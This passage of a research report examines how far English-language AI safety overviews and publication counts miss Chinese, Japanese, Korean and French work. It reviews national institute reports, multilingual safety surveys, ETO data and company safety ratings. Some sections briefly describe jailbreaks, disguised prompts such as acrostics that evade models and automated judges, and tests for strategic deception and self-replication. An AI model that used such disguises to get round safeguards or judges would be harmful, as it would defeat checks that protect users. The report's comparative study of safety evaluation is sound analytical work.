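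He had read about half of its 40 pages when he published his summary. An earlier ChinAI issue covered the first half of a CAICT governance report, also from 2025, and included a call for volunteers to help translate the rest. That report gives hallucination rates for 15 models, all above 10%. The two documents have very similar titles, and the translations don't make clear whether they are the same report, so anyone citing both should check the Chinese originals.

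Translation also takes time. The tests in the CAICT report took place in July 2025, but Ding's summary appeared in 2026. A compiler who waited for an English version would have missed the cut-off dates for both the Shallow Review and the overview by Bengio and colleagues.

Even someone who reads Chinese can miss results. In 2025, Ding argued that CAICT's safety benchmark was shrinking, because its latest update dealt only with hallucination. He withdrew that conclusion in the 2026 issue of ChinAI, explaining that he had overlooked the detailed tests of coding models. An overview that relied only on the 2025 issue would repeat his mistake.

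Western work seems to reach China more easily than the reverse. The CAICT governance report cites a German working paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), a list of security flaws in language models from an international non-profit, and Stanford University's annual AI Index. Ding takes this as evidence that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work closely. Some of what they pick up is unreliable, though. The report retells a story about DeepSeek tricking ChatGPT in a chess match, and Ding thinks the report names the wrong game.

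### The journal paper in Chinese

Liu and colleagues' paper contains no experiment, and later work in English covers most of its ideas about why an advanced system might escape control. A technical overview that omits the paper loses little beyond evidence that the work exists. The omission would matter more in a history of the field, because the paper predates ChatGPT.

Gao Wen co-authored both this paper and the Peking University survey. The survey, which is in English, is on the Shallow Review's list of related work, and other researchers have adopted terms from it, but English searches miss his Chinese paper. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the survey is also longer, more systematic and more recent. It does show that people who know a researcher's English publications may not find what they wrote in Chinese.

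### Is publishing in English enough?

Three of the four English documents have some presence in the Shallow Review, which shows that a Chinese affiliation doesn't keep work out. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* also lists a paper on collusion among AI agents by Ren and colleagues, who include researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, and one on deception in reasoning models by Wang, Zhang and Sun of Peking University. Arb Research names China's national science foundation among the funders of research on AI deception.

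A paper written in English may still go unnoticed. Neither the Fudan paper nor the Shanghai report has any of the Shallow Review's three arXiv search terms in its title, so the review must have found each one some other way unless its abstract contained a term. The review may have found the Fudan paper through LessWrong, because it drew on the forum's posts about AI and users there were discussing the Fudan team's earlier paper within weeks. If so, a Chinese paper in English has a better chance of being noticed when it makes a claim that people on English-language forums want to argue about.

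Some Chinese work is also present but hard to recognise. The forum version of the review lists *LongSafety*, a paper on keeping models safe when they handle long texts, under three authors who don't appear to have written it. The same entry lists two of the paper's actual authors, Mianqiu Huang and Xiaoran Liu of Fudan University, among its notable researchers. It also credits another paper to a different team from the one named elsewhere in the review, so the problem is probably a formatting or data error unrelated to China. An auditor who relied on the printed names would still undercount Chinese-affiliated papers.

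The two Chinese-language documents can't show whether work must be in English to be included in the Shallow Review, because one is too old for the review and the other is largely about security.

### Was the missing work redundant or out of scope?

Compilers could reply that the missing documents were outside their scope or added nothing new. The first reply holds for most of the gaps in the table. A search from 2023 could not have found a report from 2025, and a review of technical alignment work can fairly leave out tests of code security.

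Scope is a weaker explanation in two cases. Liu and colleagues' paper fits the subject and dates of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. If the International AI Safety Report turns out not to cite CAICT, scope would again be a weak explanation, because it has sections on cyberattacks, reliability and open-weight models. Timing would be a better one, since CAICT's November report came out very close to Bengio and colleagues' deadline.

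Compilers have to judge redundancy document by document. Much of the Liu paper can fairly be called redundant, but the Fudan tests are not, because their results disagree with those of Western developers. The Shanghai evaluation overlaps with tests by companies and government institutes elsewhere, but a second laboratory's results are useful when so many safety claims come from the developers themselves. CAICT's ratings would be redundant only if someone had already published comparable tests of the same models in English. The compilers can know that a document adds nothing only if one of them, or someone they trust, has read it.

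### What six documents can show

The Fudan entry shows that the Shallow Review includes some safety research from China. The Liu paper shows that a careful English search can miss an eligible paper even when it has an English abstract.

Six documents that weren't chosen at random can't show how often Chinese work is missing. The Peking University survey, the Fudan tests and the Liu paper are all unusually well known, so the sample probably makes coverage look better than it is.

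The sample is also far too small. An overview that included half of all eligible Chinese-language papers would still miss both of two randomly chosen papers a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). To conclude at the usual 5% threshold that an overview includes fewer than one in ten, an auditor would need to pick 29 eligible papers at random and find none of them in it (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

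## Research in Japanese, Korean, French and other languages

English searches can miss work in Japanese or French for the same reasons they miss Liu and colleagues' Chinese paper. "Non-English safety research" can mean research written in another language, such as a Japanese government report, or research about another language, such as an English paper that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers in Japanese. Surveys have counted the second kind far more carefully than the first.

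### What Japan publishes

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) publishes an annual report. Its *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), dated 31 March, covers the institute's guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, an open-source testing tool, standards work and foreign partnerships. The report is mostly an account of the institute's own year, although its English title describes it as a "national status report". According to Japan AISI's slides, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, a companion fact sheet covers published documents and organisations in Japan and abroad. The fact sheet is therefore the better source of leads for someone compiling a field overview.

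The institute has about 30 staff, including part-timers, and says its British counterpart has about 200. It works with five larger bodies: the research institute RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses its secretariat. As with China's AI safety association, the researchers probably publish under their employers' names. In September 2025 the institute posted a summary of each partner's safety work, which compilers of field overviews can use as a starting point.

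Much of the institute's output exists in English in some form, though the two versions often differ:

- **Annual report.** The English version, Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), asks readers to consult the original for accuracy.
- **Guide to attacks on AI systems.** The institute released a Japanese document in March 2025 and a more detailed English paper on arXiv that June. Here someone who reads only Japanese gets less.
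- **Testing tool.** About ten companies joined a task force to discuss how to improve the tool. The full report on their work is in Japanese, and English readers have a summary, Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report* (2026).

The full task force report is thus the document most likely to be available only in Japanese. Some other titles on Japan AISI's publication list have no English equivalent beside them, but an English text may exist elsewhere on the site.

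Technical papers in Japanese are more likely to appear at domestic conferences. The institute helped organise a session on the safety of large models at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2025 conference. To check whether overviews miss Japanese research, an auditor could use that session's papers as an independent list and measure what share of them the overviews include.

Japanese has separate everyday words for safety and security, which avoids some of the ambiguity of *anquan*. The institute nevertheless uses AIセーフティ, a phrase borrowed from English, broadly, to cover fairness, privacy, security and transparency. In the Japanese task force report, Japan AISI (2026) explains that the term includes both security and safety in their conventional senses. The annual report also uses 安全性, the native word for safety. A compiler would need to search for both terms and can expect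 some results to be about cybersecurity.

### France and Korea

France inaugurated its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Like the Chinese association launched the following month, it brings together existing bodies. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, lists four members: itself, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. LNE alone claims to have carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, on language, images and robotics. It has worked in the area for over 15 years, so many of these must predate the current concern with frontier models.

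A compiler therefore has to search each member separately. LNE announced INESIA in English, as did *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) from Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad. Both pages translate the French *sécurité* as "security", although the word can also mean "safety", so someone searching for a French "AI safety institute" could easily miss INESIA.

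Policy writing in French is easier to find. Barichella's *Révolution des technologies de l'intelligence artificielle à l'horizon 2035* (2026) examines how to regulate AI and set limits that keep it under human control. The Institut Jacques Delors, a think tank, published the study in June. Its subject is close to that of Liu and colleagues, but an overview limited to technical work could fairly exclude it. It also offers little evidence of whether French laboratories write up technical safety research in French.

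K-AISI, Korea's AI safety institute, publishes a forecast every quarter. *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), the Korean announcement of the third forecast, describes an analysis of news coverage from November 2025 to January 2026. The institute extracted keywords, measured how they were connected, and found that "regulation" was the most central. A group of experts then wrote three scenarios for the future. This is a study of public debate, so someone compiling a field overview can't use it to learn what Korean researchers have found. The announcement gives the keywords in English, so the news coverage may have been in English too.

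| Document | Date | Full text in | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AISI, annual report | March 2026 | Japanese, English | The institute's activities |
| Japan AISI, task force report | April 2026 | Japanese, with an English summary | Improving a testing tool |
| K-AISI, third forecast | February 2026 | Announced in Korean | News coverage and scenarios |
| Barichella | June 2026 | French | Regulation and human control to 2035 |

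None of the four is a review of the technical literature in its own language. It is unclear whether such reviews exist in German, Spanish, Portuguese or Russian, because the surveys described below searched in English and counted the languages that researchers study, not the languages they write in. An English overview that cites nothing in those languages is not evidence of whether such reviews exist.

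### Which languages researchers study

The most useful count is in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a survey of papers on the safety of large language models (LLMs). Yong, Ermis and colleagues collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They took all of them from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), because they believed these covered more languages than the big machine-learning conferences.

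The five researchers then coded the papers by hand, discarding 28% as unrelated to safety and recording the topic and languages of the rest. Where a paper didn't name its language, they inferred it from the datasets. To check consistency, pairs of coders labelled some of the same papers. Their average agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the category, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement.

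| Year | English only | Other languages or several | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |
| Total | 169 | 49 | 78% |

Yong and colleagues call the language gap "growing", which is true of the number of papers. English-only papers outnumbered the rest by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The English-only share, calculated from their counts, changed little, from 81% for 2020 to 2022 combined to 77% for 2023 and 2024 combined. Research on other languages therefore grew about as fast as research on English, from a much lower base.

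Chinese was the second most studied language, but English appeared nearly ten times as often. Other languages tended to appear in groups. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study that broad can rank languages, but it has little room to examine the slang, taboos or laws that make an answer harmful in one of them. Yong and colleagues found few papers that focused on a single non-English language, and singled out studies of Bulgarian and Nepali social media as welcome exceptions.

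Papers on non-English languages always named the languages they covered. But 50.6% of the English-only papers never mentioned English, so a reader could assume their results apply to all languages.

Every paper in this sample, including the 49 on other languages, came from an English-language venue, so the survey can't show how much safety research is written in Japanese or Chinese. Its keyword filter would also miss a study of hate speech in Arabic whose abstract never used the word "safety".

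Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies in detail. They excluded papers that studied only English, but had no rule about what language a paper was written in. However, they used English search terms and stopped at the tenth page of Google Scholar results, so they were unlikely to find much written in other languages. They acknowledge that they probably missed some valuable datasets.

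They counted 111 languages across the datasets in those studies. Chinese appeared most often (22 datasets), followed by French (19) and Italian (18). Spanish, Russian, German, Korean and Portuguese were also in the top ten. They also cite an earlier survey of safety datasets, which found that 78.5% of the datasets it covered were English-only, very close to the share in Yong and colleagues' papers.

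The two reviews seem to disagree about how many languages a study typically covers. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that single-language datasets were the most common kind, with ten in total. The results differ partly because Yong and colleagues averaged the number of languages per paper, and a few papers covering many languages raise that average sharply. The figure of ten is also hard to interpret, because Krasnodębska and colleagues say they omitted papers on only one language. If they did so inconsistently, the true number could be higher.

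Both reviews pay little attention to small languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) objects that earlier surveys group African languages into a general "low-resource" category, and describes itself as the first systematic review devoted to African and other low-resource languages.

### Does the language of a prompt matter?

Evidence suggests that models are not equally safe in every language, so testing them only in English is not enough. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced an early multilingual safety test, gives an example of a model that answered safely in English and unsafely in Chinese. Yong and colleagues reprint scores for several models of that period, on a scale where 100 is harmless. ChatGPT scored 99.0 in English, 91.9 in Chinese and 62.6 in Bengali. Vicuna's average of about 69 across ten languages hid a serious failure in Bengali, where it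 scored only 18.4.

Those models are long out of date, but Krasnodębska and colleagues report the same general pattern in studies up to mid-2025. They also found that many researchers build tests by machine-translating English prompts. Translation can introduce errors, and the translated tests cover only the risks in the English originals.

Recent Chinese benchmarks avoid this by starting in Chinese. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduce C-SafeQA, which they built at the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK with co-authors from Peking University and Shanghai AI Lab. They divided a safety policy into 269 specific risks and wrote a question and a statement for each, making 538 prompts. They disguised these in 21 ways, such as hiding a message in an acrostic, to produce 8,877 more.

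Four Chinese models (Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax) answered all 9,415 prompts. Depending on the model, between 0.93% and 3.35% of answers to the 538 plain prompts were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of answers to the disguised versions. Testing only direct requests would have made all four models look much safer than they were.

Yang and colleagues also tested seven automated judges, programs that label an answer as safe or unsafe. No judge was best at both catching unsafe answers and not flagging safe ones. All seven caught fewer unsafe answers when the prompt used an acrostic. This matters beyond Chinese because slightly over half of the studies in Krasnodębska and colleagues' review used language models as judges.

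Other AI models produced the benchmark's first set of labels, and three experts checked only samples of them. If a model faithfully translated or encoded harmful text, the answer usually counted as unsafe, which accounts for some of the failures on disguised prompts. The detailed safety policy is private, so outsiders can't see which political content counts as unsafe. The benchmark also has no matching English prompts, so it can't show whether these models are less safe in Chinese than in English.

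*Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) presents another set of Chinese prompts, 1,897 in all, on self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud and satire. A native speaker wrote them using tricks from the Chinese internet, such as underground slang and spelling out sensitive words in the Latin alphabet. The team has fully labelled 1,544 of the prompts but has not yet tested any models on them.

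### Two gaps that can hide the same risk

Both benchmark papers help with the shortage of safety tests in Chinese, but because they are written in English, they don't address the absence of Chinese-language papers from Western overviews. The imaginary overview has 200 English references, 30 of them Chinese-affiliated. Adding the C-SafeQA paper would raise its coverage share by affiliation from 15% to 15.4% (31 ÷ 201) and leave its share by language at zero. Adding the paper by Zaghouani and colleagues instead would raise neither share, because they work at a university in Qatar and the paper is in English, even though every prompt in it is Chinese.

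Citing Liu and colleagues' paper would add a Chinese-language reference to an overview but no new evidence about how models behave in Chinese, because the paper has no experiment.

Model testing and field overviews can still both miss the same risk. For example, CAICT's Chinese report includes a phrase that set DeepSeek's R1 model reasoning without end. If the flaw depends on the Chinese wording, testers who use only English prompts won't trigger it. An overview that omits Chinese-language reports won't mention it either. A compiler who read the CAICT report could include the finding in an overview and pass the phrase to someone who tests models.

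## Comparing countries by their AI safety research

National counts of AI safety papers come from the same kinds of databases and searches as field overviews, so they have similar gaps. If a database lacks most papers in Chinese but few in English, China looks less active than it is. The ranking of countries would stay the same if the database lacked an equal share of each country's papers.

The best-documented counts are in the Research Almanac, an online dashboard from ETO at Georgetown University.

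### How ETO builds its figures

The Almanac draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of records for more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, the records come from OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, The Lens, arXiv and Papers with Code. Software merges duplicates and links each article to its authors' employers and those employers' countries.

ETO then uses two models to find the AI safety papers. One, trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers, identifies articles about AI, and the other identifies those about safety. To build the safety model, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as relevant or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time, so even informed readers often disagree about what belongs in the field. ETO then wrote 83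 rules of thumb, mostly based on keywords, and trained the model on the labels these rules produced.

ETO checked the model against human labels and found a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%, so roughly a quarter of the articles the model selects are not about safety, and it misses about a fifth of those that are. These errors would largely cancel out in a comparison if their rates were the same for every country, but ETO gives only overall rates. If the model does worse on translated abstracts, it undercounts China in particular.

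ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines the term broadly, as research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment. The definition usually excludes privacy-preserving machine learning, research agendas and the use of AI against crime or computer intrusions. Public policy papers are less likely to qualify. The Fudan University paper on existential risk would probably not count even if it were in English.

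ETO's Almanac counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Its *Documentation* explains that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain, so ETO limited the tool to what it calls English-language research. The Almanac counts an article once for each country where at least one author works. If the record doesn't give a country, the article counts only toward the world total.

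### Three readings of the American and Chinese shares

ETO has published figures for three overlapping periods: the first in *The state of global AI safety research*, the second in its follow-up post, and the third on the Almanac's AI safety page. "Top-cited" articles are the 10% of each year's articles with the most citations.

| Period | Articles worldwide | US share | China's share | US share, top-cited | China's share, top-cited |
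|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The last world total is a calculation from the American count and share (11,829 ÷ 0.21).

The article counts don't support the rapid collapse in American dominance that the table seems to show. In the second period, 30% of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles. In the third, ETO counts only 11,829. The third period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so the number should have fallen only if Americans published more in 2018 than in 2024. But ETO reports on the same page that American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO must have stopped crediting some older articles to the United States.

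As a rough estimate, if each country's output grew at a steady rate, the current data imply about 1,400 American articles in 2018 and 2,500 in 2024. The American count for 2018–2023 would then be about 10,700 (11,829 − 2,500 + 1,400). That is a fifth lower than the 13,500 that ETO's earlier figures imply. For China, whose output grew by 365%, the same method gives about 5,000 articles, only 8% below the earlier 5,400.

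The United States' lead over China probably did narrow, but by less than the published figures suggest. In the current data, the United States had roughly 2.1 articles for every Chinese one in 2018–2023 and 1.75 in 2019–2024. The published figures, which mix two versions of the data, show a drop from 2.5 to 1.75.

ETO's documentation doesn't explain the fall, but two changes could have caused it by removing American articles or separating them from their authors' employers. The ETO change log for 16 October 2025 records new underlying data sources and a new version of the model that matches authors to organisations. The corpus has also lost Web of Science, a major source. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* lists it as one of six databases, but it is not among today's five.

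The rankings of organisations suggest a problem with matching articles to organisations. ETO lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the top three producers of AI safety articles in 2018–2023. Google appears to be seventh in 2019–2024, with 363 articles to Carnegie Mellon's 646, although the two periods share five of their six years. ETO doesn't combine a company's divisions, so a change in how it reads names like "Google Research" could split the company's total. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show how much each change contributed.

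In its comment on the second reading, ETO said that American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europeans among top-cited articles, and that the difference might not be meaningful. But between the two posts, the American share fell by 14 points and the European share rose by two. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a revised version of the old ones.

The three readings are best treated as separate measurements. ETO could make them comparable by recalculating all three periods with its current corpus. Outsiders can try something similar using ETO's published overlay, which applies its AI safety labels to OpenAlex and is described in ETO's *Documentation* for that tool. A count from a single version of OpenAlex would use the same data throughout, but it would also have that database's gaps in Chinese journals.

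Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described CSET's figures on AI research as covering English- and Chinese-language publications. By April 2026, Our World in Data described them as limited to articles with an English title or abstract. Someone who combined the two editions in one chart could mistake this change in coverage for a change in the amount of research.

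*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) covers AI research as a whole over a longer period. It uses OpenAlex data throughout and divides credit for joint papers between countries. The American and European shares fell over the period, while China's rose. By contrast, China's share of AI safety research stayed at 12%, provided that ETO's revisions haven't hidden a rise.

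### How many missing articles would close the gap

For 2019–2024, ETO counts 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese articles. The two countries would be level if ETO has missed 5,057 Chinese articles. These could be articles without an English title or abstract, or articles in Chinese journals that the corpus doesn't include.

ETO's data would then be missing about 43% of China's AI safety articles (5,057 of 11,829), or about 840 a year. Chinese-language natural science journals published nearly a million articles in 2023, so fewer than one in a thousand would need to be about AI safety, as ETO broadly defines it, to account for the missing articles. That number is plausible, but its plausibility is not evidence that the articles exist.

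ETO doesn't estimate how many Chinese-language articles it misses. CSET was once better placed to do so because its corpus included CNKI. CSET's *Counting AI Research* compares trends in AI publications with and without CNKI, so it's a good starting point for judging the scale of Chinese-language AI research. But it doesn't isolate safety research, where the proportion of articles in Chinese could be quite different.

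Someone with access to CNKI could make an estimate by searching for 人工智能安全 and checking a random sample of the results. Without the check, the ambiguity of *anquan* would inflate the count. Suppose the search found 10,000 articles that ETO doesn't count. The ranking would depend on how many of them met ETO's definition. China would overtake the United States with 12,772 articles if 60% did, but remain behind with 9,772 if only 30% did.

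### Missing countries and narrower definitions

The gap also depends on articles whose authors' countries are missing from the records. According to ETO, 21% of articles in the whole corpus list no author and 28% of organisations have no country. Many AI safety articles probably have no country attached either. The ten leading countries have 31,796 articles, or about 56% of the world total, even with joint articles counted more than once. Japan is tenth with 931, so the rest would have to come from about 26 more countries at Japan's level.

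The table shows what this could do to the comparison, and what a narrower definition could do. The percentages are invented.

| Assumption | US | China | Gap | US articles per Chinese article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's counts | 11,829 | 6,772 | 5,057 | 1.75 |
| 30% of each country's articles lack a country | 16,899 | 9,674 | 7,225 | 1.75 |
| 20% of American and 40% of Chinese articles lack one | 14,786 | 11,287 | 3,499 | 1.31 |
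| 20% of American and 54% of Chinese articles lack one | 14,786 | 14,722 | 64 | 1.00 |
| A narrower definition keeps 25% of each | 2,957 | 1,693 | 1,264 | 1.75 |
| It keeps 25% of American and 15% of Chinese articles | 2,957 | 1,016 | 1,941 | 2.91 |

Losses change the ratio between the countries only if they are unequal, in which case they can erase the American lead. OpenAlex gave no linked institution for 56% of the Chinese journal articles that Zhang and colleagues examined, so a loss of 54% is less extreme than it sounds. The overall loss is probably smaller, though, because those journals supply only part of ETO's Chinese articles and ETO has its own method of identifying employers.

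A narrower definition could have the opposite effect on the comparison. Concordia AI's database of frontier safety papers grew by about 18 a month in 2024, whereas ETO's figures, which use a broader definition, imply about 180 Chinese articles a month. No count of American papers uses Concordia AI's rules, so it isn't clear whether China would do better or worse on frontier safety alone. If Chinese researchers concentrate on robustness and explainability, as an informal check of CSET's research clusters suggested, China's share would probably fall.

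Comparisons of countries' AI research in general depend heavily on how AI is defined. CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* compares countries by their share of the 1% most-cited articles. A policymaker who looked only at AI as a whole would probably miss the American lead in language processing or China's progress in computer vision.

### What citations add

Analysts often use citations because a count of articles gives minor and influential papers equal weight. The United States appears to lead on this measure. ETO reports an average of 48.1 citations per American article and 35.5 per Chinese one, and nearly twice as many American as Chinese articles in the top-cited group.

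In ETO's data, Chinese-affiliated articles are almost as likely to be highly cited as American ones. About 13.5% of Chinese articles (916 of 6,772) are in the top-cited group, compared with 13.9% of American articles (1,643 of 11,829). The United States has more top-cited articles mainly because it has more articles overall.

The difference in averages is partly due to the age of the articles. Chinese output grew much faster, so a larger share of China's articles are recent and have had less time to be cited. ETO selects the top-cited group separately for each year, which largely removes this effect.

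Two other biases work in opposite directions. One is that the Chinese articles ETO can see, those with English titles and abstracts, are also the ones foreigners are most likely to find and cite. If ETO added the 5,057 hypothetical articles and none was highly cited, China's rate would fall from 13.5% to 7.7%.

Citation counts also depend on who does the citing. If a Chinese journal isn't in the corpus, citations in its articles don't count, so work that is influential mainly within China looks obscure. People tend to cite researchers they know, so a paper's high citation count may reflect its authors' connections as well as its quality. CSET finds that American AI publications continue to lead Chinese ones in international citations, and attributes this to closer ties between the United States and other leading producers of AI research.

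Collaboration makes American and Chinese research harder to separate. In CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, 33% of China's internationally co-authored papers across all fields were highly cited, compared with 10% of its other papers. In 2021, US–China collaborations made up 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of highly cited Chinese ones. ETO's method gives each country full credit for joint papers. Giving each country half credit instead would leave the American lead in number of articles unchanged but slightly increase it as a ratio.

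CSET also compared its results with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute for highly cited papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET found the United States ahead in both machine learning and language processing. The institute put China ahead in machine learning and found the two countries about level in language processing. The teams used different databases, methods of finding relevant papers, citation rankings and rules for joint authorship, so no one can attribute the disagreement to a single choice.

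### Comparing companies

Publication counts are weak evidence of what developers do with their models, so policymakers often turn to ratings of companies. One example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts assigned the grades using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, on a scale from 0 to 4.3 like that of American universities.

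| Company | Based in | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US (parent company) | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | No |

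The three Chinese companies average 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78. But the American scores vary so widely that hardly any are close to their average, and two Chinese companies outscored xAI. The Future of Life Institute itself calls inadequate safety a global problem, noting that the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe.

The evidence is mainly public documents, such as technical reports, policies and research papers, along with news reports, benchmark results and the survey. Companies decide what to publish, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Two of the three Chinese companies didn't answer the survey. The missing answers don't seem to explain the whole difference, since Z.ai did answer and scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud.

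Some indicators suit Western companies better. Of the ten on information sharing, one is whether a company reported to a G7 process and another is whether it signed the European Union's code of practice. A Chinese company that sells mostly at home has little reason to do either. The indicator on stopping users from removing safeguards is harder to meet for companies that release models users can download and modify, as Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral do. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That article puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the index has them the other way round, so it is safer to take the rankings from the index itself.

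The Future of Life Institute has taken steps to treat Chinese companies fairly. It gives its graders a short guide to Chinese law, standards and policy in each area, so that they don't assume every company regulates itself and publishes its policies the way American companies do. One of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. An auditor can also count the Chinese-language sources in the grading sheets for the three Chinese companies and check whether a reader of Chinese could have found more.

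The guide may also have raised Chinese scores. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. The graders could reasonably credit safeguards that the law requires, but comparing the scores then partly means comparing legal systems.

A recent study by the American research firm SemiAnalysis has a similar problem. Its researchers reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by launch. The figure supports the complaint, made in the Shallow Review and elsewhere, that Chinese developers do little to show their models are safe. On its own, it doesn't compare China with other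 countries, because the study includes no American companies. Counting every release separately could also lower the percentage if companies test one model in a family and release many variants.

The 3.6% probably understates how much testing Chinese companies do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public generative AI that can influence opinion. DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results.

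Treating every mandatory assessment as a test for catastrophic risk would be just as misleading. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* concludes that current measures mainly address content and security harms. An analyst who translated them all as "AI safety" and counted the assessments would make Chinese companies look far more attentive to extreme risks than the evidence supports.

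### Testing a policy argument

In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest argued in AI Frontiers that China's AI safety ecosystem "remains far less mature than its US counterpart in both technical and policy domains". They wanted readers to welcome China's new AI safety association but not to take it as proof of a serious national commitment. Their judgement matters to governments deciding how much to expect from talks with China.

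They cite no publication counts for the technical half of the claim, and ETO's counts would give it limited support. The United States has 1.75 times as many articles as China, which shows that its field is larger but not that it is more mature. Including the missing Chinese-language articles could eliminate even the difference in size. ETO advises against using the Almanac on its own to decide which country is ahead.

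Elmgren, Singer and Guest rely instead on tests for dangerous capabilities. They report that Chinese evaluators had paid limited attention to strategic deception and weapons of mass destruction before Shanghai AI Lab published its July 2025 results. This evidence is stronger because it concerns the risks they are writing about. Finding earlier Chinese-language tests for those risks would weaken it, but finding another 5,057 Chinese articles on explainability or noisy data wouldn't. The right check is therefore to search institute reports for earlier tests rather than count more papers.

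China's AI safety policy looks less mature than that of the United States on catastrophic risk, but not on the regulation of AI products in general. When the article appeared, China had a binding national rule on assessing generative AI before release, while the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law. California, however, had just passed a law, effective January 2026, that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* finds China's mechanisms for preparing for such risks underdeveloped and recommends that China require similar plans.

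The evidence on company commitments is also disputed. A reader of the AI Frontiers article replied that the second version of the Chinese safety pledge, which DeepSeek hadn't signed, was only a work plan still awaiting signatures. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had already reported how they were carrying out the first version. The reply links to a CAICT page but not to any independent check of what the companies did. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* contradicts part of the reply, reporting that five companies outside the original group signed the updated version. DeepSeek's absence is still weak evidence about its safety work, because a company can test its models without signing a pledge or sign one without acting on it.

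## How to include Chinese and other non-English work in a new overview

This procedure is written for Chinese, but it also works for Japanese, Korean or French with different databases and search terms. Most of the guidance and nearly all the measured error rates come from medicine, where reviewers have much more experience with foreign-language studies than compilers of AI safety overviews do.

### Fix the scope

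The compiler first decides which languages, subjects and types of document to cover. Covering only English takes the least time and money. Adding Chinese journals and theses requires a subscription and a reader fluent in Chinese, and adding institute reports and standards means searching many websites by hand.

Cochrane, the medical review organisation, expects its reviewers to look for relevant studies in every language. *Identifying translators to assess and extract data from studies in different languages* (Deppe, Shackleton and colleagues, 2026) repeats that rule and explains how to find translators. An AI safety overview doesn't have to follow this rule, but a compiler who limits the languages covered should explain why.

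The most common mistake is to define the scope in terms that make sense only in English. "Safety but not security" is hard to apply to papers about *anquan*, which can mean either, so it is better to list the risks the overview covers, such as loss of control or help with making weapons. The compiler should also decide in advance whether to include tests for forbidden political content.

### Choose the databases

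A team that already uses Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex can search them at no extra cost, but they hold little Chinese-language work. CNKI and Wanfang Data hold far more but require a subscription. Journal websites and WeChat are free but slow to search, and the searches are hard for others to repeat.

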